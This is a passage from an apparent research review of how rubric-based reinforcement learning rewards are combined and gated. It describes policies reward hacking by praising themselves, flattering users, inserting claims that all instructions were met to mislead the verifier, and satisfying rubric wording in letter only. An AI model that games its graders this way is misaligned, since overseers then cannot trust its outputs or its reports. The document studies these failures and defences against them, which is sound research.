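The effect of grouping on the policy's incentives follows from a short calculation. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$, and assume that the criteria are independent. The probability that a group passes is then the product of its members' probabilities. If group $I_k$ has weight $W_k$ and the total weight is $W$, the expected reward is

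$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_k \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{i \in I_k} p_i.$$

Each criterion appears in only one group, so differentiating with respect to $p_i$ leaves one term:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \in I_k,\ j \neq i} p_j.$$

This is the *marginal incentive*, the rate at which expected reward grows as the policy improves on criterion $i$. Under a weighted sum it is $w_i / W$, regardless of how the policy does on the other criteria.

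The emergency group in the car accident rubric has 59/233, or 0.253, of the total weight. Suppose for simplicity that it has four equally weighted criteria. The policy meets three of them 90% of the time, but meets the fourth, recommending urgent care, only 30% of the time.

- Under a sum, each criterion has a marginal incentive of 0.253 / 4 = 0.063.
- In the group, recommending urgent care has an incentive of 0.253 × 0.9³ = 0.185.
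- Each of the three easy criteria has an incentive of 0.253 × 0.9² × 0.3 = 0.062.

Recommending urgent care more often is now worth three times as much as improving on an easy criterion. Within any group, the incentive to improve on a criterion is inversely proportional to its pass rate, so the policy gains most by improving on the one it misses most often.

If the policy meets each of the four criteria only 30% of the time, each incentive drops to 0.253 × 0.3³ = 0.007, about a ninth of its value under the sum. Grouping helps most when a response is nearly complete and gives little guidance when most of the group is missing. A hard gate has the same weakness at a low pass rate.

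The training runs do not clearly confirm the formula. Groups missing one criterion in the untrained model's answers were completed more often by the end of training than groups missing more, but this also happened in every run with the weighted sum.

The judge also has to apply the all-or-nothing rule correctly, because separate verdicts on each part aren't multiplied together. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges unanimously refused. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. This kind of mistake made up a similar share of the weak and strong training judges' mistakes, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes overall. A ProRubric paragraph has many parts, so some of its supposedly hard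 verdicts may give credit for partial success.

Grouping changed how the edits affected the reward. Naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points without grouping, but lowered it by 0.3 when the criteria were grouped in their original wording. Under ProRubric the change was +2.2, with an interval that just includes zero. Adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric and by 1.4 with the original wording, so the rewritten text and its failure clauses seem to matter for that edit.

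Deleting the most important recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric. This may be because, under the formula, if the untrained model's answer already fails a group, deleting a recommendation from that group can't lower the reward further. The policy must learn to complete the group before keeping the key recommendation makes much difference to its reward.

### Changing the reward one part at a time

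After training with ProRubric, the 4B model scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Its appropriateness score was 10.8 points higher than with the sum, and the gain ranged from 7.7 to 15.5 points across the three seeds. The 8B model scored 45.8 on appropriateness with ProRubric and 29.5 with the sum. The ProRubric-trained model's reply about the feverish baby was 5,277 characters long and met both physician criteria.

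The researchers then trained variants to find which part of the change was responsible. The table shows averages at 4B and, for appropriateness, the standard deviation across seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
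| Sum with half the response limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, original wording | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

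Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the summed reward. The wording of the criteria was unchanged, so the gain must come from how the reward combines them. Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

The holistic score uses Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one rating for the whole checklist. It has no groups, failure clauses or all-or-nothing rule, yet it matched ProRubric at 4B and scored slightly higher at 8B, 47.6 to 45.8. It also penalized the needless test by 4.5 points in the editing experiment, so the judge apparently recognized bad advice without a clause that named it.

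The most direct test of whether groups should be all-or-nothing had the judge give each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points instead of a pass or a fail. Appropriateness was 36.3, half a point below ProRubric. That difference is well within the noise, so the paper does not claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better than partial credit.

When all criteria are in a single group, the whole rubric becomes one all-or-nothing criterion, and about two thirds of the sampled groups of eight rollouts had zero variance. Appropriateness still reached 36.9, although coverage was 1.5 points below ProRubric's. The policy evidently learned a lot from the remaining third of the rollout groups, but less about the rest of the checklist.

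In all the successful variants, no criterion has a separate reward. A designer who wanted the benefit without the risk of zero-variance groups could use partial credit or a holistic score. Based on these results, neither would reduce appropriateness.

### Weights, length and staying close to the original model

The simplest alternative was to reweight the criteria. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria (13.5% of the total), gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero, and subtracted a point for needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, no better than under the original sum.

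This doesn't rule out much larger weights. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with about 38% of the total, less than the others combined.

Halving the response limit didn't help much either. It cut the average length by 42% but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show that length is harmless. The weighted sum and ProRubric with partial credit are a better comparison, because their answers were about equally long (11,700 and 11,500 characters) but differed by 10 points in appropriateness.

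A *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the untrained model, restored most of the lost appropriateness when it was strong enough. Under the sum, the strongest penalty gave scores of 49.3 on appropriateness and 28.4 on coverage, so the model had learned little. A weaker penalty worked well with ProRubric, which scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty. For someone who cares more about appropriateness than coverage, ProRubric with the weaker penalty looks better than ProRubric alone.

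A second team found that a holistic score limits the damage from long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compared a weighted sum with a holistic score while training a 31-billion-parameter medical model. After 200 steps, the model trained with the sum scored higher on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, by 56.2 to 50.5. Its answers were about twice as long, and after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8, against 31.9 for the model trained with the holistic score.

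According to NAVER, a holistic rating stops rising once further details no longer change the judge's overall impression, whereas a sum increases with each remaining criterion the answer meets. The reversal is large, but the comparison seems to use only one run of each reward. The length effect was also much greater than in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the holistic score shortened answers by only 9%.

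*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that the combining rule hardly matters. With the criteria and verdicts fixed, it compared several ways of weighting and nesting them, and none gave consistent improvements. But it used the rubrics only to evaluate responses, not to train a policy. The finding may not hold in training, because two rules can agree on ordinary responses and still disagree on the ones that a policy learns to write to raise its reward.

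### The sum or the missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues reported a similar reversal four months earlier and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weighted-sum reward, also using RubricHub's rubrics. In the medical run with a strong training judge, a panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

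On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the declines to what the rubrics leave out. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or undesirable content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it can become bloated or misleading.

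Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is correlational. Responses got longer and made more incorrect claims as the policy met more of these "presence" criteria, but nobody tested whether changing the balance of criteria would reduce the damage. Each configuration also had only one training run. They suggest reweighting the criteria and adding targeted negative ones as the next experiments.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains rough versions of both. Reweighting had no effect, as described above. The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. In a rubric with four groups, this criterion made up a fifth of the new total weight.

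Under the weighted sum, this addition raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. It also raised ProRubric from 36.8 to 43.1 and the holistic score from 36.7 to 44.1. The gains from the two changes are nearly additive, which suggests that the changes address different problems. The combining rule matters even when the criteria stay the same, but Mahmoud and colleagues are right that the criteria omit something important.

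The added criterion requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so an improvement on the test is hardly surprising. The training judge was also unreliable on this criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failing grades the judge had given to the untrained model's answers and considered 52% of them unjustified.

The single-group results further support the missing-criteria explanation. Even with ProRubric, appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model. The paper attributes this gap to the remaining compensation across groups. But using a single group removes that compensation, and it scored 36.9, about the same as ProRubric. If compensation caused most of the remaining loss, removing it should have helped. More likely, long answers still passed because neither the criteria nor the failure clauses penalized length enough, or because the judge was too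 lenient.

A third paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deliberately biases judges and studies how policies come to exploit those biases. It criticizes Mahmoud and colleagues for documenting judges' weaknesses without explaining their causes. Judge errors probably contributed to the medical results too. Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected the untrained model's answers in 27.5% of verdicts on positively weighted physician criteria. After training with the sum, this share was 44% to 46%.

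It isn't clear that reinforcement learning is the right choice here if appropriateness is the main goal. The researchers also fine-tuned the 4B model on example answers from RubricHub, each the best of six according to its rubric. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model's 54.1, and matched ProRubric on coverage. The same kind of rubric did not reduce appropriateness when it was used only to select examples. However, fine-tuning lowered the 4B model's scores by 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions, while ProRubric kept its exam score and gained on science.

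### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains, with a separate policy for each. They scored 200 prompts per domain on four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained 4B model on this measure. Scores on this measure aren't comparable with those above.

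| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, a holistic score over the original criteria did nearly as well as ProRubric. In science, neither that score nor grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting each criterion separately and still summing the scores didn't help much either. The science rubrics include requirements such as deriving a threshold energy, and the paper suggests that a judge struggles to check a long list of these at once. In science, a designer apparently has to change both the wording and the grouping.

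Science criteria are also harder to satisfy by mentioning a checklist item without explaining it. Of 300 such edits, 195 left the reward unchanged. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points, so the policy could gain reward by writing more. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other domains have 27 to 32 positive ones. Four domains are too few to tell whether the difference comes from the subject or from the number and weighting of criteria.

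It is debatable whether the longer science answers are worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers from the policy trained with the sum in 262 of 300 comparisons, because it gave more weight to their greater completeness than to their length. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of the comparisons it decided consistently.

On writing tasks, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy, and its score improved under either reward. The paper does not establish why, but mentions the possibility that a writing policy works new material into the text instead of appending it.

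Grouping can also make answers leave out too much. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully a model covers a scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 at 4B and the sum-trained policy scored 62.9, with a similar gap at 8B. ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main methods and occasionally omitted niche ones that the sum-trained policy listed, which may be the methods a reader of a literature review is looking for.

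## Vetoes written against observed reward hacking

In the clinical case, physicians could say before training which advice an answer mustn't leave out. Reward hacking is harder to plan for, because designers often learn how a policy will exploit a rubric only after it has done so. Two systems, Rubicon and CARE, base gated items on exploits found in training. Both search the highest-reward responses for ones that scored well by exploiting the rubric, then give zero to later responses that use the same exploit.

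### Rubicon's veto on praise

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes Rubicon, a system from Ant Group and Zhejiang University for training on creative writing, emotional support and other tasks with no single right answer. It uses more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both together. Each dimension of a rubric has a description, a weight and ordered score levels, and the baseline reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

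The early training runs concentrated on a few abilities, and the policy soon learned to exploit some of the criteria. Its reward rose sharply without any real improvement. The researchers then examined the rollouts with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring exploits into types, and wrote a *defense rubric* against them. They used this rubric in every later stage of training.

The printed version looks for two things:

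- **Opening praise.** The first sentence compliments the user's question, as in "This is a great question."
- **Self-evaluation.** The response praises itself, for example in a closing note that calls it comprehensive and well structured.

A response that does either gets zero, whatever its other merits.

Opening with a compliment does little harm, so the case for a veto here differs from the one in medicine. If self-praise can lead a judge to give higher scores on unrelated criteria, the judge's other verdicts can't be trusted either. The designer doesn't know how large this inflation is, so a fixed penalty might be too small to cancel it, while setting the reward to zero works whatever its size.

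Huang and colleagues' appendix prints the check as instructions for a language model, which can make mistakes, though they call it a deterministic filter. Even a model that follows the instructions correctly could penalize a direct answer or miss flattery. If someone asks whether a survey question is well worded, a reply that begins "Yes, your question is good" could get zero because that sentence praises the user's question. Praise in the second sentence doesn't count as opening praise, so a policy could keep flattering users by moving the compliment there.

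The veto is one of four changes to the weighted sum. Saturation functions make further gains on a dimension worth less once its score is high. Interaction terms let the value of one criterion depend on another. A nonlinear rescaling widens the gaps between high-scoring responses, whose scores tend to bunch together. Huang and colleagues give no formulas for these and don't say which rubrics used them. Saturation somewhat limits how far high scores on some dimensions can make up for a low score on another, but only the veto rules this out.

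### What the 5.2 points measure

The trained model, Rubicon-preview, averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, up from 65.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it started from. The 5.2-point gain took only about 5,000 training examples, but it was uneven across benchmarks. The score on Judgemark V2 rose by 13 points, which accounts for over a third of the total gain, while the score on IFEval, which tests compliance with checkable instructions, fell by 1.9.

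No experiment isolates the effect of the veto. The 5.2 points are the combined effect of the rubrics, the selection of training prompts, the order of the training stages, the aggregation steps and the defense rubric. Huang and colleagues compare a policy trained only on instruction-following rubrics with one trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics. Each improved on its own kind of task and got worse on some tasks of the other kind. This result supports training in stages, but it doesn't test how the reward treats a failed item.

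They credit the defense rubric with ending the reward spikes and allowing longer training, but include no reward curves from before and after its introduction. Such curves would show the effect of checking for praise, but not whether a large penalty might have worked as well as a veto.

### One training step in CARE

The defense rubric came from a review between training runs, whereas *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes new gated items during training. The method, whose name stands for Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution, came from Tsinghua University and the company Meituan in September 2026.

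Earlier work had also changed rubrics during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to do research and write up the results, objected that static rubrics don't adapt as the policy tries new behavior. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes *DR Tulu*'s approach as continually generating negative rules against the hacking that training exposes. Li and colleagues object that earlier methods compare the policy's responses only with one another or with those of a reference policy. If every rollout cheats in the same way, comparing them won't reveal it.

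CARE therefore has GPT-4.1 write a reference answer, called an *anchor*, for each prompt before training. GPT-4.1 can see the rubric when it writes the anchor. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 checked 10,000 anchors for unmet criteria, invented facts and unsafe content. Both models accepted 93.8% of the anchors, and all 9,000 training prompts come from that group.

A training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts for each prompt. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marks every criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the share passed.
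2. The code picks the rollout with the highest reward and lists the criteria it passed.
3. The same judge model compares that rollout with the anchor. For each passed criterion, it decides whether the rollout meets it in substance, as the anchor does, or only in letter. Differences in length or style don't count as hacking, and neither does an honest failure.
4. If it finds an exploited criterion, it either rewrites that criterion or adds a new one. Under the printed instructions, both carry the label [Resist], which makes them gated items.
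5. If it finds no hacking, it looks for the largest real difference in quality between the rollout and the anchor, and turns that into an ordinary criterion.
6. GRPO updates the policy.

Li and colleagues call step 4 the *Adaptive* branch and step 5 the *Chase* branch. Any [Resist] items in a rubric act as a hard gate on the share of criteria passed, so failing one of them sets the reward to zero.

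In one CARE example, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast. The original criterion required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. Comparing this response with the anchor, which is a broadcast script, shows that the policy used the wrong sense of "script". CARE added the item "Is the generated script a sports broadcast or announcement script, not a programming script?"

The judge's verdict was correct, since Python code is a script, so a stronger judge wouldn't have helped. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as hacking the rubric rather than the verifier. Fixing it means changing what the rubric requires.

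### Why averaging may be too weak a repair

Suppose the sports rubric had five criteria. The code passed four of them, for a reward of 0.8, and a mediocre broadcast script passed three, for 0.6. The new item adds a sixth criterion, which the code fails and the script passes. Under averaging, both now score 4/6, or about 0.67. Under the veto, the code gets 0 and the script still gets 0.67.

An idealized calculation in *CARE* helps to show why a tie isn't enough. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. After $T$ updates with step size $\eta$, the relative probability of two responses $a$ and $b$ is

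$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t(a)-r_t(b)\big).$$

Every update adds the current difference in reward to a running total. While the code's reward is 0.2 higher than the broadcast script's, each update strengthens the policy's preference for code. If the repair produces a tie, the total stops changing and the policy keeps the preference it has already learned. A difference of 0.67 in the other direction reverses that preference. GRPO's updates are more complicated than this, and Li and colleagues say that the calculation doesn't prove their repairs succeed.

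It isn't clear how soon a new item takes effect. In CARE's pseudocode, the revised rubric applies in the same step, which would mean scoring the 16 rollouts again, but in the text it applies when the prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. The overhead estimate includes one extra comparison per prompt and no second round of scoring, so training probably used the delayed version. If so, over three passes through the data, gates have no influence during the first pass, and items added in the last pass never affect training.

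Each gate also applies to only one prompt. An item about broadcast scripts can be very specific, but it doesn't help when the policy exploits a vague word elsewhere. Rubicon's defense rubric applies to many prompts, so it has to be right for all of them. Self-praise also appeared in CARE, where responses ended by commending the assistant's excellent skills, even though the judge's instructions already gave this trick as an example.

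### Veto against averaging

Li and colleagues tested the veto by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with only the Adaptive branch, once with the veto and once with the [Resist] items averaged with the other items. The table also includes some of their other results for the same starting model.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench CSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 | 1.20 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
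| Fixed rubric plus two generic anti-hacking items | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.94 |
| Adaptive, averaging | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Adaptive, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Adaptive, veto, no anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Chase only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 2.98 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

Arena-Hard-2.0 compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a stronger model. InfoBench breaks instructions into separate requirements and measures how many the answer meets. FollowBench adds constraints one level at a time, and its CSL score is the average number of consecutive levels a model satisfies.

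The veto raised the Arena-Hard score from 3.4 to 5.3, but both scores are close to zero (GPT-4 gets 79.3). On InfoBench the difference is 2.1 points. On FollowBench it is 0.11 levels, equivalent to getting one level further on about one in nine series of constraints. Two generic items with no veto scored slightly higher on FollowBench, at 2.94, but far lower on Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals for this comparison. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the noise in Arena-Hard scores. Its 7B model scored 2.7 before training and 4.1 after, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 over three runs. A gap of 1.9 would be nearly four times the noise that these figures imply. But those runs seem to repeat the evaluation and not the training, so variation between training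 runs could be larger.

Li and colleagues repeated the training for full CARE with three different seeds. All three runs ended with a 45.0% win rate against the GPT-4.1 anchors, while the main run ended at 47%. This close agreement is weak evidence of how much two single runs of the Adaptive branch might differ.

Of these two runs, the one with the veto does better on all eight listed scores, including those for easy and hard InfoBench instructions. The scores overlap and come from the same pair of models, so they are much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments. The veto probably helped here, but the size of its benefit could easily change in another run.

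The comparison also omits an averaged version with larger weights on the [Resist] items. In a rubric of six equally weighted criteria, failing one [Resist] item removes only a sixth of the reward, and a heavier penalty might have closed the gap without a hard gate.

Gated items were not the main source of CARE's gains either. Chase, which adds only ordinary criteria, scored 9.3 on Arena-Hard, against 5.3 for Adaptive with the veto. At the end of training, full CARE's win rate against the anchors was 23 points above Adaptive's, with a 95% interval of 15 to 29 points. The gates seem to matter more for keeping those gains. Chase alone reached its highest win rate around step 200 and then declined, while the full method kept improving through step 300. Nobody trained full CARE with averaging instead of the veto, so checking for hacks may have been enough to prevent the decline.

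### When the new item is wrong

A badly written veto item has the same power to reject a response as a well-written one. In another of Li and colleagues' cases, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols. The new [Resist] item requires the response to use only Arabic and avoid unauthorized switching between languages. That is reasonable for most prompts, but if the prompt were about programming, a strict judge might reject every answer that wrote "Python" in Latin letters.

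If the item were averaged with five other criteria, such an answer would lose a sixth of the reward and could still beat a worse answer in pure Arabic. Under the veto it gets zero, so training favors whatever passes the item, however poor it is otherwise. If no rollout passes, the prompt provides no learning signal. An item that is too narrow does less harm, because it misses some cheating but leaves the rewards for that cheating unchanged.

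To prevent overbroad items, CARE's instructions tell the judge to avoid vague words such as "appropriate" or "unnecessary" and to name the unwanted behavior with an example. But the judge cannot loosen or remove an existing [Resist] item. It may rewrite an ordinary criterion that the policy exploited, or merge a new quality requirement into an ordinary criterion, but must copy everything else unchanged. The search for hacking covers only criteria that the top rollout passed, so a gate that wrongly rejects every rollout is never reviewed. Li and colleagues criticize earlier methods for accumulating rubric items that nobody can cleanly correct, but their own gates can accumulate in the same way.

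Because mistakes have such serious consequences, the researchers audited the Adaptive branch's decisions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed all of them, and human annotators reviewed 200. The researchers then repeated the audit for a version without anchors.

| Audit result | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree that it was hacking | 95.2% | 65.3% |
| The models disagree | 0.5% | 17.1% |
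| Both models reject the finding | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Human agreement | 99.1% | 67.1% |

Out of every 1,000 findings, both models would reject about 43 with an anchor and 176 without one. Without an anchor, the judge has nothing concrete to compare an unusual answer with, so it has to decide from its own knowledge whether the answer is a trick.

The training results fit this account. With the veto but no anchors, the policy scored 77.4 on InfoBench and 2.57 on FollowBench, below the 81.2 and 2.65 it reached with the original rubric. Its Arena-Hard score still improved, from 2.0 to 4.4. On InfoBench and FollowBench, the harm from wrong gates may have outweighed the benefit of correct ones. But Li and colleagues would have needed a fourth run, with averaging and no anchors, to show that the veto amplified the damage.

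Even when auditors agree that a response was cheating, the new item may wrongly penalize honest responses later. The published percentages also exclude the hacks that CARE missed. The two models that audited the decisions had also approved the anchors, so they could have missed the same problems both times, although the human reviewers found even fewer problems. A later section works out the effect of a judge's mistakes in applying a well-written item.

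CARE also needs a prompt that has a good reference answer. GPT-4.1 can write a credible sports broadcast, but if the reference model couldn't solve a problem, a correct but unfamiliar answer from the policy might look like an exploit.

### A veto on part of the reward

A wrong veto does less harm if it cancels only the part of the reward that the policy is exploiting. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for image generation. Its reward adds up a score from a model of human preferences, a checklist for what the prompt requests, and, where the user's intent is strict, a checklist for unwanted additions. The policy learned to raise the preference score with unrequested garbled text, or with photorealism in images meant to be cartoons.

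They standardize each score, so that zero is the average in the training batch. If $z$ is an image's preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit, the score becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - v\max(z, 0).$$

When a detector flags an image, the rule caps its preference score at 0 but leaves its checklist score unchanged, so a false alarm can't remove the credit for following the prompt. An image with a preference score of 1.2 and a checklist score of 0.5 would normally earn 1.7, but it earns 0.5 if flagged. A preference score of −0.4 stays at −0.4, because the image gained nothing from the exploit.

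The drawback is weaker enforcement, because a flagged image can still outscore an unflagged one that has a below-average preference score or a worse checklist result. That would work poorly for the sports script, where the Python code is useless no matter how many other criteria it meets.

Each detector applies only to prompts where the behavior would be a fault, so photorealism doesn't count against an image whose prompt calls for it. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but for photorealism the judge compares the policy's image with one the untrained model made from the same prompt, in both orders. This reference image only has to show where the policy started, so unlike CARE's anchors, it doesn't have to be excellent.

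Ban and colleagues give no extra reward for avoiding an exploit, because they don't want the detectors to become targets. In CARE, a [Resist] item acts as a veto, but passing it also counts towards the average. Because of the veto, every response that earns any reward has passed all the [Resist] items, so the policy can't use them to make up for other failures. Averaging alone would allow this, since an item such as "not a programming script" gives easy credit to every response that never cheated in that way.

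### Repairs without a new gate

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each step so that the policy can't settle on exploiting a fixed list. This avoids the work of writing new items and the risk of writing them badly. But it would have done little to stop the sports script if the other criteria also accepted code. Anyone combining it with a veto would also have to exempt the veto items from dropout, since a cheating response could earn its full reward on any step where the veto was dropped.

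*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training, when the policy hasn't yet learned anything from them. A reviewer who noticed at that stage that "a script" was ambiguous could change it to "a sports broadcast script", and the rubric would need no [Resist] item for that loophole. The paper presents such repairs as complementary to defenses used during training, which can still respond to exploits that nobody anticipated.

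## Instruction following: full reward only when every criterion passes

Rubicon and CARE turn a few items into gates and still combine the others into a score. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give a response a reward of 1 if it passes every criterion in its rubric and 0 if it fails any. With verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the reward is

$$r = \prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i.$$

RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), a method from Meta, trains models to follow detailed instructions, which may combine a word limit, a tone and a fixed layout. It treats every criterion as a veto item, so there are no minor items whose scores are added up.

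### The rubric, the verifier and two extra criteria

One of the paper's rubrics is for a request for hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria cover the number of hikes, the formatting of the headers, the length of each description, the order, whether hiking times are included, how those times are formatted, and whether two trails from an earlier reply were replaced. The sample response meets six of them, but its headers are only bold, and the user also wanted them italicized and underlined. The response would earn 0.86 if the reward were the average over the criteria, but under RIFL it would earn 0.

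People wrote the training prompts, and a fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's own model, wrote the rubrics. Its criteria matched those of human experts with an F1 score of 0.79, up from 0.64 before fine-tuning. Some of the unmatched criteria may require things the user never wanted, and a response that fails any one of them still can't get the full reward.

A second fine-tuned Maverick, the *verifier*, judges the responses. It first learned to imitate experts' verdicts and justifications on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with the share of its verdicts that matched the experts' as a partial-credit reward. Its agreement with experts (F1) rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

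In early runs, the policy added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses to mislead the verifier. He and colleagues therefore added two criteria to every rubric: the response must contain no odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete. Because every criterion is a veto, these two work like Rubicon's defense rubric. If the reward were instead an average over the hiking rubric's criteria, each would control only a ninth of it.

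He and colleagues report that the extra criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this only with examples and don't count how often the artifacts appeared. In one example, a teacher asks for jokes about numbers. The policy trained without the two criteria annotates its jokes with the requirements they met and then repeats the list several times, while the policy trained with them writes five jokes and stops.

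Another example compares the effects of two verifiers on a request for an invitation to a dragon-themed party, with a limit of five exclamation points. After training with the original Maverick as judge, the policy rewrites the invitation repeatedly, trying to meet the limit. After training with the fine-tuned verifier, it writes one clean invitation, but that invitation contains ten exclamation points and would still earn zero reward if judged correctly.

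### All-or-nothing, fractional and mixed rewards

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with each of three rewards: all-or-nothing, the fraction of criteria passed, and an equal mix of the two. They tested the resulting models on AdvancedIF, their benchmark of 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics. Its three categories average between 6 and 10 criteria per conversation. The score is the percentage of responses that pass every criterion, as judged by o3-mini.

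| Reward | Complex instructions | Multi-turn context | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction passed | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but the other two rows look unreliable. The three scores for the mixed reward average 52.8, but the reported average is 55.7, which is identical to the first score, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The mixed reward comes second if the average is right and the first score should be 64.3, but last if the first score is right.

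The fractional row is also odd because it is the only one in the paper where a model does better on multi-turn context than on complex instructions. If the two numbers were swapped by accident, the all-or-nothing reward does better in every category. As printed, the fractional reward does better on multi-turn context by 8 points but leaves the policy 11 points worse on complex instructions than before training. The average is the same either way.

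The 4.5-point lead over the fractional reward is about two and a half times the standard error expected from sampling this many test prompts, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, but the paper reports no repeated runs to check this.

The test also favors the all-or-nothing reward, because AdvancedIF scores responses by the same rule. A policy trained on the fraction of criteria met could meet more criteria in total but produce fewer responses that meet all of them. He et al. don't report the share of criteria met. Of the rewards, they tested only the all-or-nothing one on other benchmarks, where its policy gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge (long conversations) and 0.1 on IFEval.

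The extra criteria may also have affected the comparison. They lose most of their effect when averaged with the other criteria, so the fractional run may have suffered from the self-praise they were meant to stop.

### Why explicit constraints suit the rule

One broken constraint can make an answer useless. Surge AI, which supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and annotations, gives the example of a kitchen schedule that mustn't assign pork preparation to anyone with a religious dietary restriction. If the schedule breaks that rule, the manager has to redo it, even if it meets all the others.

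Every criterion in an all-or-nothing rubric should come from something the user asked for. The designer doesn't have to decide which items are critical or how much weight to give each one. ProRubric's single-group variant made a whole medical rubric all-or-nothing and lost some coverage of the many optional details in clinical checklists.

But under this rule, the penalty doesn't depend on how serious a failure is. In the hiking example, a missing underline lowers the reward as much as recommending the two trails the user wanted replaced.

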